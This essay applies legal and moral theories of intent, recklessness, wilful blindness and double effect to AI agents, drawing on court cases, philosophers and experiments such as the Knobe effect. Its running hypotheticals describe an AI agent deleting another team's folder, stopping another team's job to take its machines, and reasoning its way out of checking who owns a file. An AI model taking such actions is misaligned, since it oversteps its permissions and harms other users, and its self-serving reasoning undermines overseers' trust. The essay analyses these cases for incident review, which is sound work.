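Calling an agent reckless combines a fact about the agent with a judgement about its conduct. The agent must be aware of the risk, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in its situation. No fixed probability can settle that judgement. As Ashton (2021) points out in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, the severity of the harm also matters: a one-in-200 risk may be reasonable if only a window could break, but not if someone could die.

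The Code applies its tests separately to what a person does, the circumstances and the results. An agent can therefore delete a folder on purpose while being mistaken about who owns it. Under section 2.04, a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. An honest mistake about ownership rules out knowledge, but the agent may still have been negligent in making it.

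Defendants can't rely on the defence of mistake if they would have been guilty of another offence had the facts been as they supposed, although the mistake can reduce the seriousness of the conviction. An agent that sets out to destroy one team's folder and destroys another's by mistake can't use the mix-up as a defence. By the same reasoning, if a model mistakes a real system for a simulation, it matters whether its conduct would have been acceptable in the simulation.

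### When foreseen harm counts as intended

The Code distinguishes purpose from knowledge, but the difference often doesn't affect the verdict. Proof of a more culpable state of mind also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, and if a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, recklessness is enough. Even a statute that requires a person to act "wilfully" normally requires only knowledge.

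English law reaches a similar result for murder by stretching the word "intention". In the leading case, the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury, and the prosecution accepted that he had wanted neither. The trial judge told the jury it could find intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Law Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

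Under the test the House of Lords approved in R v Woollin, a jury may not find intention unless death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant appreciated this. Lord Steyn called a result foreseen as virtually certain "an intended result". The direction to the jury is more guarded, because it only sets out when they may *not* find intention, which leaves some room for hard cases. Ashton describes the lawyer J. C. Smith's example of a father who throws his child from a burning building, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injury but that the fire would kill. Smith argued that a person whose purpose is to avoid a result shouldn't count as intending it.

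Lawyers call this extended kind of intention *oblique*, as opposed to *direct* intention, where the person aims at the result. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, gives the example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die if it explodes. If the bomb is unreliable, their deaths are not virtually certain when he plants it, so he could avoid a finding of intention by using bad equipment. The Commission therefore suggested asking what he knew would happen *if he succeeded in his purpose*.

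Virtual certainty is a high threshold. Lord Steyn accepted that a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of a disposal team might not be guilty of murder, because the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. He didn't find this troubling, since manslaughter can also carry a life sentence. He added that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law.

Some areas of law require that the harm was the purpose of an act, so even certain foresight is not enough. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which Ashton cites, a racially discriminatory effect does not by itself make a US law unconstitutional unless discrimination was its purpose. Some claims over economic harm also require purpose. Otherwise ordinary competition would be unlawful, since a firm that cuts its prices usually knows that its rivals will lose business.

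In the case of the delayed job, a rule like the one in *Woollin* would let a jury find that the agent intended the delay if it was virtually certain the delay would happen, even though the delay was only a side effect of its plan.

### Wilful blindness

When liability requires knowledge, people have a reason not to find things out. The US Supreme Court dealt with this in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer was a foreign model, so it carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any US patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He missed SEB's patent and cleared the design.

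The Court held that Pentalpha could be treated as having known about the patent if it had been wilfully blind. Wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court considered that too close to recklessness, but it upheld the verdict because it could see no motive for withholding information from the lawyer other than to avoid learning of the patent.

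Justice Kennedy dissented on the ground that wilful blindness "is not knowledge". A person can believe there is a high probability of infringement and still conclude there is none. Section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code partly allows for this by treating awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge unless the person actually believes it does not exist. Unlike the Supreme Court's test, the section doesn't require deliberate avoidance.

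Suppose the agent in the midnight job suspects that the folder belongs to another team, and a single command would show the owner. If the agent goes ahead without bothering to check, it is reckless. If it writes in its chain of thought that it should not check because it might then have to leave the folder alone, that is good evidence of wilful blindness.

In a third version, which is harder to classify, the agent checks, sees the other team's name, and reasons that the label must be out of date. The Supreme Court's test does not clearly cover an agent that looks at the evidence and then explains it away. If the agent believes its explanation, it has made a mistake of fact, perhaps a negligent one. If it produced the explanation because it needed the space, wilful blindness seems a fairer description, though this extends the legal term. The written reasoning could look identical in both cases.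 To investigate, one could rerun the task with plenty of free disk space and see whether the agent still dismisses the label.

### How well people tell the states apart

*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested whether ordinary people can use the Code's categories. There was little earlier research, and its results conflicted. In one study, 46 students could reliably distinguish only the two extremes, intent and negligence. In another, the punishments people chose broadly followed the Code's order.

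Shen and colleagues wrote 30 short stories in which a man named John causes harm, ranging from spoiled junk mail to death. Each story had five versions, one for each of the Code's four mental states and one in which John was blameless. Only the second of the story's three sentences changed between versions, so any difference in people's answers had to come from John's state of mind. Nine criminal law professors sorted the 150 versions with 84% accuracy, which suggests that the wording mostly conveyed the intended state of mind.

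The researchers then recruited American adults online. Each participant read one version of every story, with six examples of each state of mind. In the first experiment, 196 people rated how much John should be punished, from 0 to 9, without seeing any legal definitions. They punished purposeful harm most, negligent harm much less and blameless harm least, as the Code assumes. But whether they punished knowing or reckless harm more varied from story to story. The two ratings differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those, participants punished reckless harm more. Giving other participants the definitions, either once or throughout, did not remove the confusion.

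In another experiment, 201 people had the definitions in front of them while choosing which one matched John's state of mind. Guessing would have been correct about 20% of the time.

| John's state of mind | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

The low scores suggest that people punished knowing and reckless harm alike partly because they had trouble telling them apart. This confusion can't be the whole explanation, because in a further experiment even participants who sorted at least 75% of cases correctly showed no significant difference in how they punished the two.

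Shen and colleagues suggest several reasons. Having a purpose differs in kind from lacking one, and being aware of a risk differs in kind from being unaware of it, but knowledge and recklessness differ only in how likely the person thinks the harm is. People may also see a reckless person as more threatening. The stories may also have raised punishment ratings for recklessness, since some of the reckless versions described John as callous, choosing to ignore the risk or simply not caring, while the knowing versions described only what he understood.

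The confusion can greatly affect a defendant's sentence. In Colorado in 2011, a knowing killing normally carried 16 to 48 years in prison, while a reckless one carried two to six years, or possibly no prison at all. Real jurors also have a harder task than the participants did, because no witness tells them what the defendant was thinking.

The 2011 experiments covered only knowledge of future results. In *Decoding Guilty Minds*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018) studied knowledge of existing facts, such as whether a briefcase contains drugs, and found that people could apply the categories largely as the Code assumes. But participants tended to regard recklessness as sufficient for punishment where legislatures and courts tend to require knowledge.

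People who classify AI incidents may have the same trouble telling "knowing" from "reckless". A report should include the agent's own estimate of the risk wherever the log contains one, because reviewers who disagree about the label may still agree that the agent wrote "this will probably break their job".

### Ashton's definitions for algorithms

Ashton tried to restate the legal categories in terms that could apply to software without assuming a human mind. In these definitions, an agent directly intends a result if four conditions hold when it acts:

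1. It could have acted differently.
2. It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. By its own estimate, its action could cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, either explicitly or implicitly. The aim is implicit if the agent had an alternative that it estimated was less likely to cause the result.

An intended result doesn't have to be likely, or even happen. A sniper who takes a very long shot still intends to kill, and the agent that tried to delete the other team's folder intended the loss whether the command worked, failed or set off the security script. Any intermediate result that the agent causes and needs for its goal is also directly intended. Ashton takes this rule from an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt an official.

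For oblique intent, a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), gives a formula. Let *a* be the action, *y* the result the agent intends, *x* the side effect and *C* a threshold close to certainty. The agent obliquely intends *x* if, by its own estimate, either of these is true:

- P(*x* given *a*) > *C*
- P(*x* given *a* and *y*) > *C*

The second condition covers the unreliable bomb. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers have only a 1.5% chance of dying, so the first condition fails. But they are certain to die if the plane is destroyed as the bomber intends, so the second condition holds. Similarly, if an agent submits a job that has a 10% chance of running tonight and will certainly make another team late if it runs, the agent obliquely intends the delay by this definition.

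Ashton's definitions replace the Code's test of what a person was aware of with a test of what an agent was *capable* of observing or inferring. Courts have to infer a defendant's beliefs from conduct, but Ashton expects that investigators could inspect an algorithm's estimates directly. This suits a program that calculates explicit probabilities, but a language model may never produce a probability for the harm, and its chain of thought may not include whatever estimate influenced its action.

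Implicit aim is the most doubtful change. Ashton defends it as reflecting how courts infer a purpose from someone's choice of action, but taken literally, it counts almost every foreseen side effect as directly intended. The agent in the delayed job could have run at a lower load, which would have been less likely to make anyone late, so all four conditions hold for the delay. They also hold for the passengers' deaths, which Ashton treats as only obliquely intended. Passing over a safer alternative is better used as evidence of an aim than as part of its definition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) adopts several of Ashton's requirements in its formal definition but covers only direct intent, so side effects never count as intended.

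Ashton also considers a deployed algorithm that no longer learns. If it will do something illegal whenever certain conditions arise, it could arguably count as committed to doing so from the day it is deployed. Ashton compares this idea to the "pre-crime" of *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, and warns that the idea could cause unexpected problems.

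### What a model should have known

Ashton does not formally define recklessness or negligence, and notes that both depend on a standard from outside the agent. This is the central difficulty for negligence. A negligent agent failed to notice something it should have noticed, and "should have" is undefined until someone specifies what a competent agent would have noticed.

The traditional standard is the reasonable person, which jurors can apply because they have a lot of experience in common with the defendant. They have much less in common with a model, which may know more about file permissions than most system administrators and still miss something a new employee would notice.

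Ryan Abbott, a law professor whose work Ashton discusses, proposes asking what would be reasonable for an algorithm given the current state of the art. A court would need experts to explain the state of the art, and the standard would rise as models improved, so a deletion that was excusable one year could be negligent the next. Abbott also warns that if self-driving cars and human drivers had to meet a single standard, improvements in the cars would eventually raise it beyond what people could meet.

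An investigator could instead compare what the model did with what it usually does. Investigators can often rerun a model in roughly the same situation a hundred times, which no court can do with a defendant. If the model checks the folder's owner in 95 of 100 reruns, the original failure was a lapse. This comparison is useful evidence but a poor standard on its own, since a model that never checks would never count as negligent.

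Written rules are easier to apply. If the operator has told the agent to confirm ownership before deleting anything from shared storage, the agent should have confirmed it. But the operator then sets the standard, and an operator who writes no rules could never have a negligent agent. Developers also have an interest in a low standard. A standard from a regulator, a court or an industry body would be more credible. Until one exists, a report that calls an agent negligent should name the standard it used and who wrote it.

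Whatever the standard, a finding that an agent should have foreseen a harm is not a finding that it did. English law once confused the two. In *DPP v. Smith* (1961), a driver tried to escape arrest with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman died. The House of Lords held that the driver was deemed to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed this in 1967, and murder has since depended on what the defendant actually had in mind. The broad use of "know" by Shah and colleagues, which covers anything in a model that could in principle predict the harm, risks a similar confusion. (The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would avoid the problem by judging AI systems without reference to intent.)

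The people behind the agent may also have had information it lacked. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder once in every thousand clean-ups, each time by mistake. An operator who runs a thousand clean-ups a night has about a 63% chance of losing somebody's files each night. If the operator has seen the error rate and changes nothing, the operator may well be reckless, even though the agent deleted the files by accident.

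## Whether harm as a means is morally worse

Criminal courts often treat someone who knew that harm would follow much like someone who wanted it. But under the doctrine of double effect, harm is harder to justify as a means than as a foreseen side effect.

### From Aquinas to the modern conditions

The doctrine began with a question about self-defence. Augustine had argued that a private person who kills an attacker acts from excessive self-love. Thomas Aquinas disagreed in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, an article of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*. He wrote that one act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended". A man who kills an attacker in self-defence intends to save his own life, not to cause the attacker's death.

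Aquinas didn't excuse every unintended death. He held that a man who defends himself with more violence than he needs acts unlawfully. Private citizens may not intend to kill even to save themselves, although soldiers and officers of justice may do so for the public good. In the next article, Aquinas adds that someone who kills by chance can still be guilty of murder if he didn't take enough care.

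Later Catholic writers turned this into a list of conditions. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* quotes a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. A person may do something that they expect to have both a good and a bad effect if all four of these are true:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
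4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The conditions are explicit enough that *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) sets out to make them computable. The delayed job meets the first three conditions because running a calculation is a neutral act, the agent intends to finish on time, and the delay doesn't help it do so. Whether it meets the fourth depends on how important the deadline is compared with the other team's night of work, and on how likely the delay is. The stopped job fails the third condition because the agent gets its machines by ending somebody's work. An agent that ran at full load out of spite would fail the second condition but not the third, because the harm would be its goal and not its means.

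Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, argued that these conditions are too weak. Someone who foresees harm to others must also try to reduce it, even if that means accepting some extra risk to themselves or giving up some of the benefit. The encyclopedia treats this as a further condition. An agent that expects to make another team late could run at a lower load for part of the night, warn the team or ask its operator for a later deadline. If it only writes "their job will finish late", it fails Walzer's condition, even if the delay is clearly a side effect.

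Double effect is not a general excuse for side effects, though people sometimes use it as one. A doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of painkiller can't justify the death by saying it was only foreseen. A terror bomber may hate killing children and want only peace, but neither the regret nor the good final purpose excuses the killing. The doctrine does allow some harm as a means, such as when a dentist prods a tooth to find out where it hurts.

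The traditional doctrine absolutely forbids only certain grave harms as means, above all killing the innocent. A lost night of computing is not that kind of harm, but a milder version of the doctrine could apply to it, such as the one Wedgwood (2009) set out to defend in *Degrees of Double Effect*. Under this version, no harm is absolutely prohibited, but other things being equal, it is worse to cause a bad result by carrying out an intention to cause it than to cause the same result while only foreseeing it. An important enough deadline could then justify stopping the other team's job, but it would have to be more important than a deadline that justified delaying it.

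### Why aiming at harm might be worse

Thomas Nagel tried to explain what is wrong with aiming at harm in *The Limits of Objectivity*, one of The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. He imagines a car accident on a lonely road in winter. The friends in your car are badly hurt, and the only other car nearby belongs to an old woman who has locked herself in her bathroom in fear. She might tell you where the keys are if you twisted her small grandchild's arm outside the door. If only outcomes counted, the choice would be easy, because a twisted arm is a much smaller evil than your friends not getting to a hospital. But Nagel thinks it is hard not to see a serious dilemma.

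Nagel's explanation uses the same feature as Bratman's third mark of intention. Someone who aims at a result adjusts what they do to make sure of it. If the child felt no pain, you would twist harder or try the other arm. The child wants you to stop because it hurts, and you go on for the same reason. Nagel thinks that evil should repel us, and that aiming at it, even as a means, lets it guide our actions in a way that a foreseen side effect does not.

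Nagel raises the obvious objection that the person twisting the arm is really guided by the good of saving their friends. He accepts that the choice looks this way from outside, as a choice between two states of the world. But people also act from their own position in the world, and from there the immediate task is to cause a child pain. He thinks the two points of view conflict and that there is "no natural resolution". His argument describes very well why aiming at harm seems wrong, but by his own account it doesn't settle whether the outside view should take priority.

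Warren Quinn's defence in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) focuses on the victim. He argues that in harmful direct agency, where the agent involves people in something for its own purposes, the agent offensively presumes that they are available to be used. He thinks such an act needs a larger benefit to justify it, but isn't always wrong. In the stopped job, the agent treats machines that another team is using as if they were spare.

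In *A problem for the doctrine of double effect* (1998), Sophia Reibetanz objects that people can have the same offensive reasons for doing things that seem permissible. If acting for those reasons is always wrong, Quinn's argument implies that some actions double effect is supposed to allow are wrong.

Lawrence Masek offers a third defence in *Intention, Character, and Double Effect*. He argues that people have a closer relation to what they intend than to what they merely foresee, partly because "the action also forms the agent". On this view, someone who habitually causes harm on purpose becomes a different kind of person from someone who accepts it as a side effect.

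### The same act for different reasons

The stopped job and the delayed job differ in more than intention, so they are not a fair test of these arguments. Stopping the job also takes machines away from people who had a right to use them, which might be wrong whatever the agent intended.

A fairer comparison keeps the act, the harm and the foresight the same. Suppose that running at full load tonight would help an agent meet tomorrow's deadline in two ways. The calculation would go faster, and the other team would fall eight hours behind and miss its next turn on the machines, which the agent could then use. Either effect would be enough to meet the deadline. One agent runs at full load to speed up the calculation, and another does so to get the other team's turn. Both agents foresee both effects.

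Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed two bombers who would drop the same bombs on the same military target next to a children's hospital, one to destroy the target and the other to kill the children and terrorise the enemy. Suppose a pilot asks in advance whether he may drop the bombs, and we answer that it depends on his intention. "What a queer performance this would be!" Thomson wrote. She thought it absurd for him to decide by examining his own intention, when the reasons for and against bombing are facts about the war, the target and the hospital. Similarly, an operator deciding whether to approve the full-load run would ask about the deadline, the delay and the alternatives.

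McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, replies that double effect doesn't require people to examine their own intentions. A conscientious person usually hasn't formed an intention until they have decided what is permissible. A pilot who already plans to terrorise the enemy can ask whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*, and Thomson agrees that this reason can't justify killing the children. McMahan concludes that acting on it would be impermissible.

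In another of Thomson's examples, Alfred wants to hasten his dying wife's death and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says surely he may give it to her. McMahan answers that "permissible" has several senses, because an act can be permissible given the facts but not given what the agent believes, or the reverse. Incident reports need the same distinction. If an AI agent tries to destroy another team's files and happens to delete only files nobody needed, the deletion was permissible given the facts but not given what the agent believed.

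Thomson also argues from the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Many people think this is permissible because the one death is a side effect. Thomson adds a stretch of track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley will still kill them unless it hits the one person and stops. Hitting him is now a means of saving them, but Thomson thinks an extra bit of track can't make a major moral difference.

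McMahan has never shared this intuition. He imagines that the bystander, after diverting the trolley, finds she can free the man on the loop. She would have to leave him there, because she needs his body to stop the trolley. To McMahan, that looks very much like pushing him onto the track. This example will persuade only readers who already feel that the loop matters.

### Scanlon's alternative

T. M. Scanlon agrees that these cases need explaining but thinks double effect explains them wrongly. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, he describes a hospital with enough of a drug to save either one patient or five others. It is permissible for the doctors to give it to the five. In another version, the five need organ transplants, and the doctors could get the organs by withholding the drug from the one patient and letting him die. Everyone Scanlon asked thought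 this was wrong. The doctors withhold the same drug from the same man in both versions, and he dies in both, so their intention seems to make the difference.

Scanlon argues that the duty to treat a patient has exceptions, including when other patients need a scarce drug, but not when they need the patient's organs. The doctors who want the organs would act wrongly whatever they intended, because no exception covers what they do. The same explanation can apply to the stopped job. Teams that share machines might accept that one team's heavy use will sometimes slow another down, without accepting that a team short of machines is allowed to stop someone else's work.

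In the full-load pair, both agents have the same justification available, so on Scanlon's view the run is permissible for both or for neither. The agent that sought the vacant turn still reasoned badly, because it counted another team's loss in favour of its plan. Scanlon treats this as a criticism of how the agent decided. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he separates an act's permissibility from its meaning, which Karol Wołk describes as what the act expresses in terms of moral concern.

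Intentions can indirectly affect whether an act is permissible. Scanlon gives the example of a man who tells his troubles to a friend who seems sympathetic but plans to turn them into a comic novel. The friend is wrong to go on listening, because the man would not be confiding in him if he knew of the plan. A company that lets an AI agent read its records for one purpose could make a similar complaint if the agent was reading them for another.

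Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, objects to Scanlon's explanation. Scanlon permits deadly force in war when it brings a military advantage. Terrorising civilians can shorten a war, so to condemn terror bombing, Scanlon has to deny that shortening a war this way counts as a military advantage. Cavanaugh thinks this denial is ad hoc.

Scanlon also argues that people can choose what to do but not what to see as a reason, so permissibility, which concerns choices, can't depend on their reasons. McMahan replies with the example of a man who could save a stranger with almost no effort or risk, but doesn't see her need as a reason to save her and has no other reason to do so. If he can't choose to see her need as a reason, Scanlon's argument seems to imply that he has no duty to save her, which is hard to believe.

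Wedgwood thinks that Thomson's and Scanlon's objections both rest on misinterpretations of double effect. Wołk similarly says that Scanlon attacks an absolutist version, in which permissibility depends only on the agent's intention. But Thomson's objection would also apply to a milder version, in cases where intention decided whether the act was permissible. Philosophers remain divided, and McMahan, who defends the relevance of intention, wrote in 2009 that double effect had probably become a minority position.

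### Consequences and indifference

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so most of them would judge both cases in the full-load pair the same way, since the results are the same. They would also allow an agent to stop another team's job if that were necessary to produce the greatest good. The psychologist Joshua Greene thinks people's reluctance to push someone in front of a trolley to save five others is irrational. Anscombe traced consequentialist thinking to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that people are no less responsible for what they foresee than for what they intend.

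Consequentialists have to explain away the widespread sense that killing a patient for his organs is wrong even if it saves five people, while defenders of double effect have to explain why anyone should do something that makes things worse overall. Nagel probably describes the state of the argument most candidly, as a conflict between the two points of view.

Scanlon reports a more specific doubt from Jonathan Bennett. Our opinion of a person depends on what they ultimately want and what they are willing to let happen to get it. But Bennett wasn't convinced that it also matters whether they adopt a harm as a means or merely put up with it. If it doesn't, someone who foresees a harm and doesn't care could be as bad as someone who intends it.

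Suppose one agent stops the other team's job only after looking for free machines, asking its operator and saving the team's progress. Another agent knowingly delays the team by just as long and ignores a five-minute fix that would have prevented the delay. The indifferent agent seems worse, although only the careful one used harm as a means. A defender of double effect can agree, because the indifferent agent fails Walzer's condition.

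If both agents are equally careless, the comparison is closer. The agent that needs the harm will work to keep it going, while the indifferent agent won't. But an agent that needs one vacant turn has no use for further harm, whereas a completely indifferent agent would carry on even if the delay grew to a week. The view that indifference is as bad as intention is therefore most plausible when the indifferent agent would accept any amount of harm.

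### Three separate verdicts

The arguments so far concern whether the act was permissible, how bad the agent's way of deciding was, and what the victim can complain of. The table applies the main positions to the full-load pair. None of these philosophers discusses the case, so the entries are inferences from their views.

| Question | Defenders of double effect | Scanlon and Kamm | Consequentialists |
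|---|---|---|---|
| Was the run permissible? | It is harder to justify for the agent that wanted the vacant turn | The same answer for both agents | The same answer for both agents |
| Was the agent's way of deciding bad? | Worse for the agent that wanted the vacant turn | Worse for the agent that wanted the vacant turn | Only if it tends to produce worse results |
| What can the other team complain of? | Losing eight hours and, for Quinn, being used | Losing eight hours, if that was unjustified | Losing eight hours, if that was not for the best |

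Philosophers disagree most about whether victims have a stronger complaint when the harm is intended. Quinn thought people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harm. Frances Kamm disagrees, because everything that happens to the terror bomber's victims would also have happened to them in the permissible raid.

McMahan tests this with the case of a man whose enemy is about to murder him. You could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you are permitted to let him die. You then realise that the murder might damage his organs, which could save several other people, so you shoot him yourself at the moment his enemy would have killed him. He is no worse off than if you had done nothing, but you still seem to have violated his rights. If so, people can have a complaint about how they are treated even when the treatment leaves them no worse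 off. Kamm can't easily dismiss the example, because she accepts that killing is often worse than letting die, but a consequentialist can dismiss it by denying that the man has any such right.

The verdict on an agent can also differ from the verdict on whoever is in charge of it. McMahan imagines a commander with a justified target and two pilots. One has good intentions but will probably miss, while the other is highly skilled but wants to kill the children in the hospital next door. McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot, even though that pilot will act impermissibly. He would also rather prevent 101 accidental deaths than 100 murders. So even a firm defender of double effect thinks the amount of harm matters much more than the intention when a third party is deciding what to prevent.

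McMahan adds that commanders are responsible for what their subordinates do, and subordinates for their own motives. This division assumes that subordinates can be responsible for something.

### When the agent is not a moral subject

Many writers on AI deny that an AI agent can be morally responsible. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) accepts that people can judge a language model's outputs by moral standards, but argues that a system that generates text by predicting the next word lacks the commitments and authorship that responsibility requires. Others think the question is more open. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that earlier writers who claimed machines can't appreciate reasons ignored what machine learning can do. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some authors use "artificial moral agent" in a sense borrowed from software engineering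 that doesn't involve responsibility or rights.

If the sceptics are right, parts of the case for double effect don't apply to AI agents, because nobody can reproach an agent for its motives and an agent that feels nothing has no sense of doing something awful. But Nagel's central observation applies to any agent that adjusts its behaviour to keep a harm going, and software can do that. This gives a reason to distrust and change the agent's policy, the way it tends to act across many situations. In the full-load pair, if the other team catches up, the agent aiming for the vacant turn may look for another way to hold it back. An evaluator can call that policy dangerous without blaming the agent.

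Quinn's argument applies only partly to AI agents. An agent can plan as if other people's machines were available for its use, but if the wrong lies in an offensive attitude, someone must hold that attitude, perhaps the people who deployed the agent. Masek's claim that actions form the agent who performs them applies fairly literally when developers train a model further on records of its actions, but not when the model stays fixed.

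Scanlon's criticism of how an agent decided can also apply to an AI agent's decision procedure, though the act may not express anyone's concern or contempt. Walzer's condition hardly changes, because an evaluator can check whether the agent looked for a less harmful option. The consequentialist view does not depend on whether the agent has a mind.

Nye, in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, removes intention from the doctrine of double effect, which many philosophers read as being about the agent's state of mind. Nye argues that what matters is whether a benefit comes at someone else's expense. Nye is writing about moral reasons in general, but this version could apply to an agent with no mind. It would distinguish the stopped job, where the agent gains its machines through the other team's loss, from the delayed job. It would probably not distinguish the two agents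 in the full-load pair, because the same benefits come from the same loss in both.

Responsibility for the harm must then fall on someone else, or on nobody. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that laws requiring intent could shield the use of AI from liability, because current AI agents don't have intentions the way humans do. They would apply objective standards of conduct and hold the people who design, deploy and use AI responsible. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) adds that calling a system a moral agent can hide the fact that no human is answering for what it does.

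That leaves cases where nobody can find a responsible human. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI system that trades stocks without human confirmation, using bank accounts it controls. The paper argues that if such a system can do serious harm and has no identifiable owner, ways to hold the system itself accountable would be useful.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without granting the agent legal personhood. They treat an AI system's legal status as a separate question from who is liable for its conduct and how to govern it. Under this approach, the team whose job was stopped might be able to bring a claim against the company that ran the agent and use the agent's plan as evidence of deliberate interference, even if the agent itself could not deserve blame.

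## How people decide whether harm was intentional

To use an agent's plan as evidence, someone has to interpret what the plan was for, and that person usually already knows what went wrong and how bad it was. Psychologists have found that this knowledge changes whether people call an act intentional, even when the description of what the actor wanted and expected stays the same. This can affect both the people who write incident reports and those who read them.

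### The everyday concept

In a 1997 study, Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found five components in what people ordinarily mean when they call an action intentional. The person has a *desire* for some outcome, a *belief* that the action will lead to it, an *intention* to perform the action, *awareness* of performing it, and the *skill* to do it reliably. The agent in the stopped job has all five, at least in the thin sense that applies to software. It wants the machines, believes that ending the other team's process will free them, plans to end it, keeps track of the command it is sending, and knows how to use that command.

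People generally call a success intentional only if it came from skill rather than luck. If someone wants a penny to land on heads and it does, people say that the person *intended* heads. They don't say that the person landed it on heads *intentionally* unless they have seen evidence of practice. But people seem to relax this requirement for bad acts. They call a killing intentional even if it took a very lucky shot, but they don't call a lucky bull's-eye intentional. One explanation is that they think of the killing as done by pulling the trigger, which takes little skill. People would probably also say that an AI agent broke into a server intentionally even if it guessed the password on its first try.

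In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar repeated the first part of the 1997 study with 46 people and then with 817. As in the original, participants largely agreed about which behaviours were intentional, and giving them a definition of the word made no detectable difference. People evidently share a concept of intentionality and apply it without needing a definition.

### The chairman experiment

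Malle and Knobe concluded that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was specifically trying to bring it about. If that is right, people should not say that the agent in the delayed job intentionally made the other team late. Knobe (2003) judged this conclusion too hasty in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*.

Joshua Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the programme will *help* the environment, and the chairman says he doesn't care at all about helping it.

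Of the people who read the first story, 82% said that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, but only 23% of those who read the second said that he intentionally helped it. This difference is the side-effect effect, often called the Knobe effect.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. In one version, his order moves soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and 77% said he put them there intentionally. In the other, it moves them out of it, and 30% said he did that intentionally. Across both experiments, participants on average gave the characters who caused harm 4.8 out of 6 for blame and those who helped 1.4 out of 6 for praise. The more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional.

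Suppose that, in the delayed-job example, running at full load had instead made the other team's results arrive early, because both jobs needed the same intermediate file. The agent notes this in its chain of thought and follows the same plan as before, for the sake of its own deadline. If people judge the agent as they judge the chairman, most will say that it delayed the team intentionally in the original case, but few will say that it helped the team intentionally in this one.

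Later studies have found even larger differences. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a replication database, lists two successful replications from 2018. In the larger one, Many Labs 2, the gap between the two stories was 1.75 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.70 to 1.80), compared with 1.45 in the original. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, gave the chairman stories to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found that 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional.

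The gap was about 11 percentage points wider among people in managerial positions and about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues looked at many characteristics without firm predictions, so these differences need confirming. If the difference for managers is confirmed, it would matter in practice, because managers often approve a company's incident reports.

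In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh tried to replicate the effect with 16 new stories and 416 Iranian university students, but didn't find the pattern in any story. With only 26 students per story, the study is weak evidence against the chairman result. It gives better reason to doubt that every kind of side effect produces the same gap, so we can't assume that a reviewer reading about deleted files will be off by 80 points.

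### Why a bad side effect seems intentional

Researchers still disagree about the cause, including whether people are making a mistake, which affects what an investigator should do about it.

Knobe thinks people aren't making a mistake, because the ordinary concept of acting intentionally is partly moral. *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* (Knobe and Burra, 2006) contrasts this concept with that of an *intention*, which people seem to apply by considering only the agent's state of mind.

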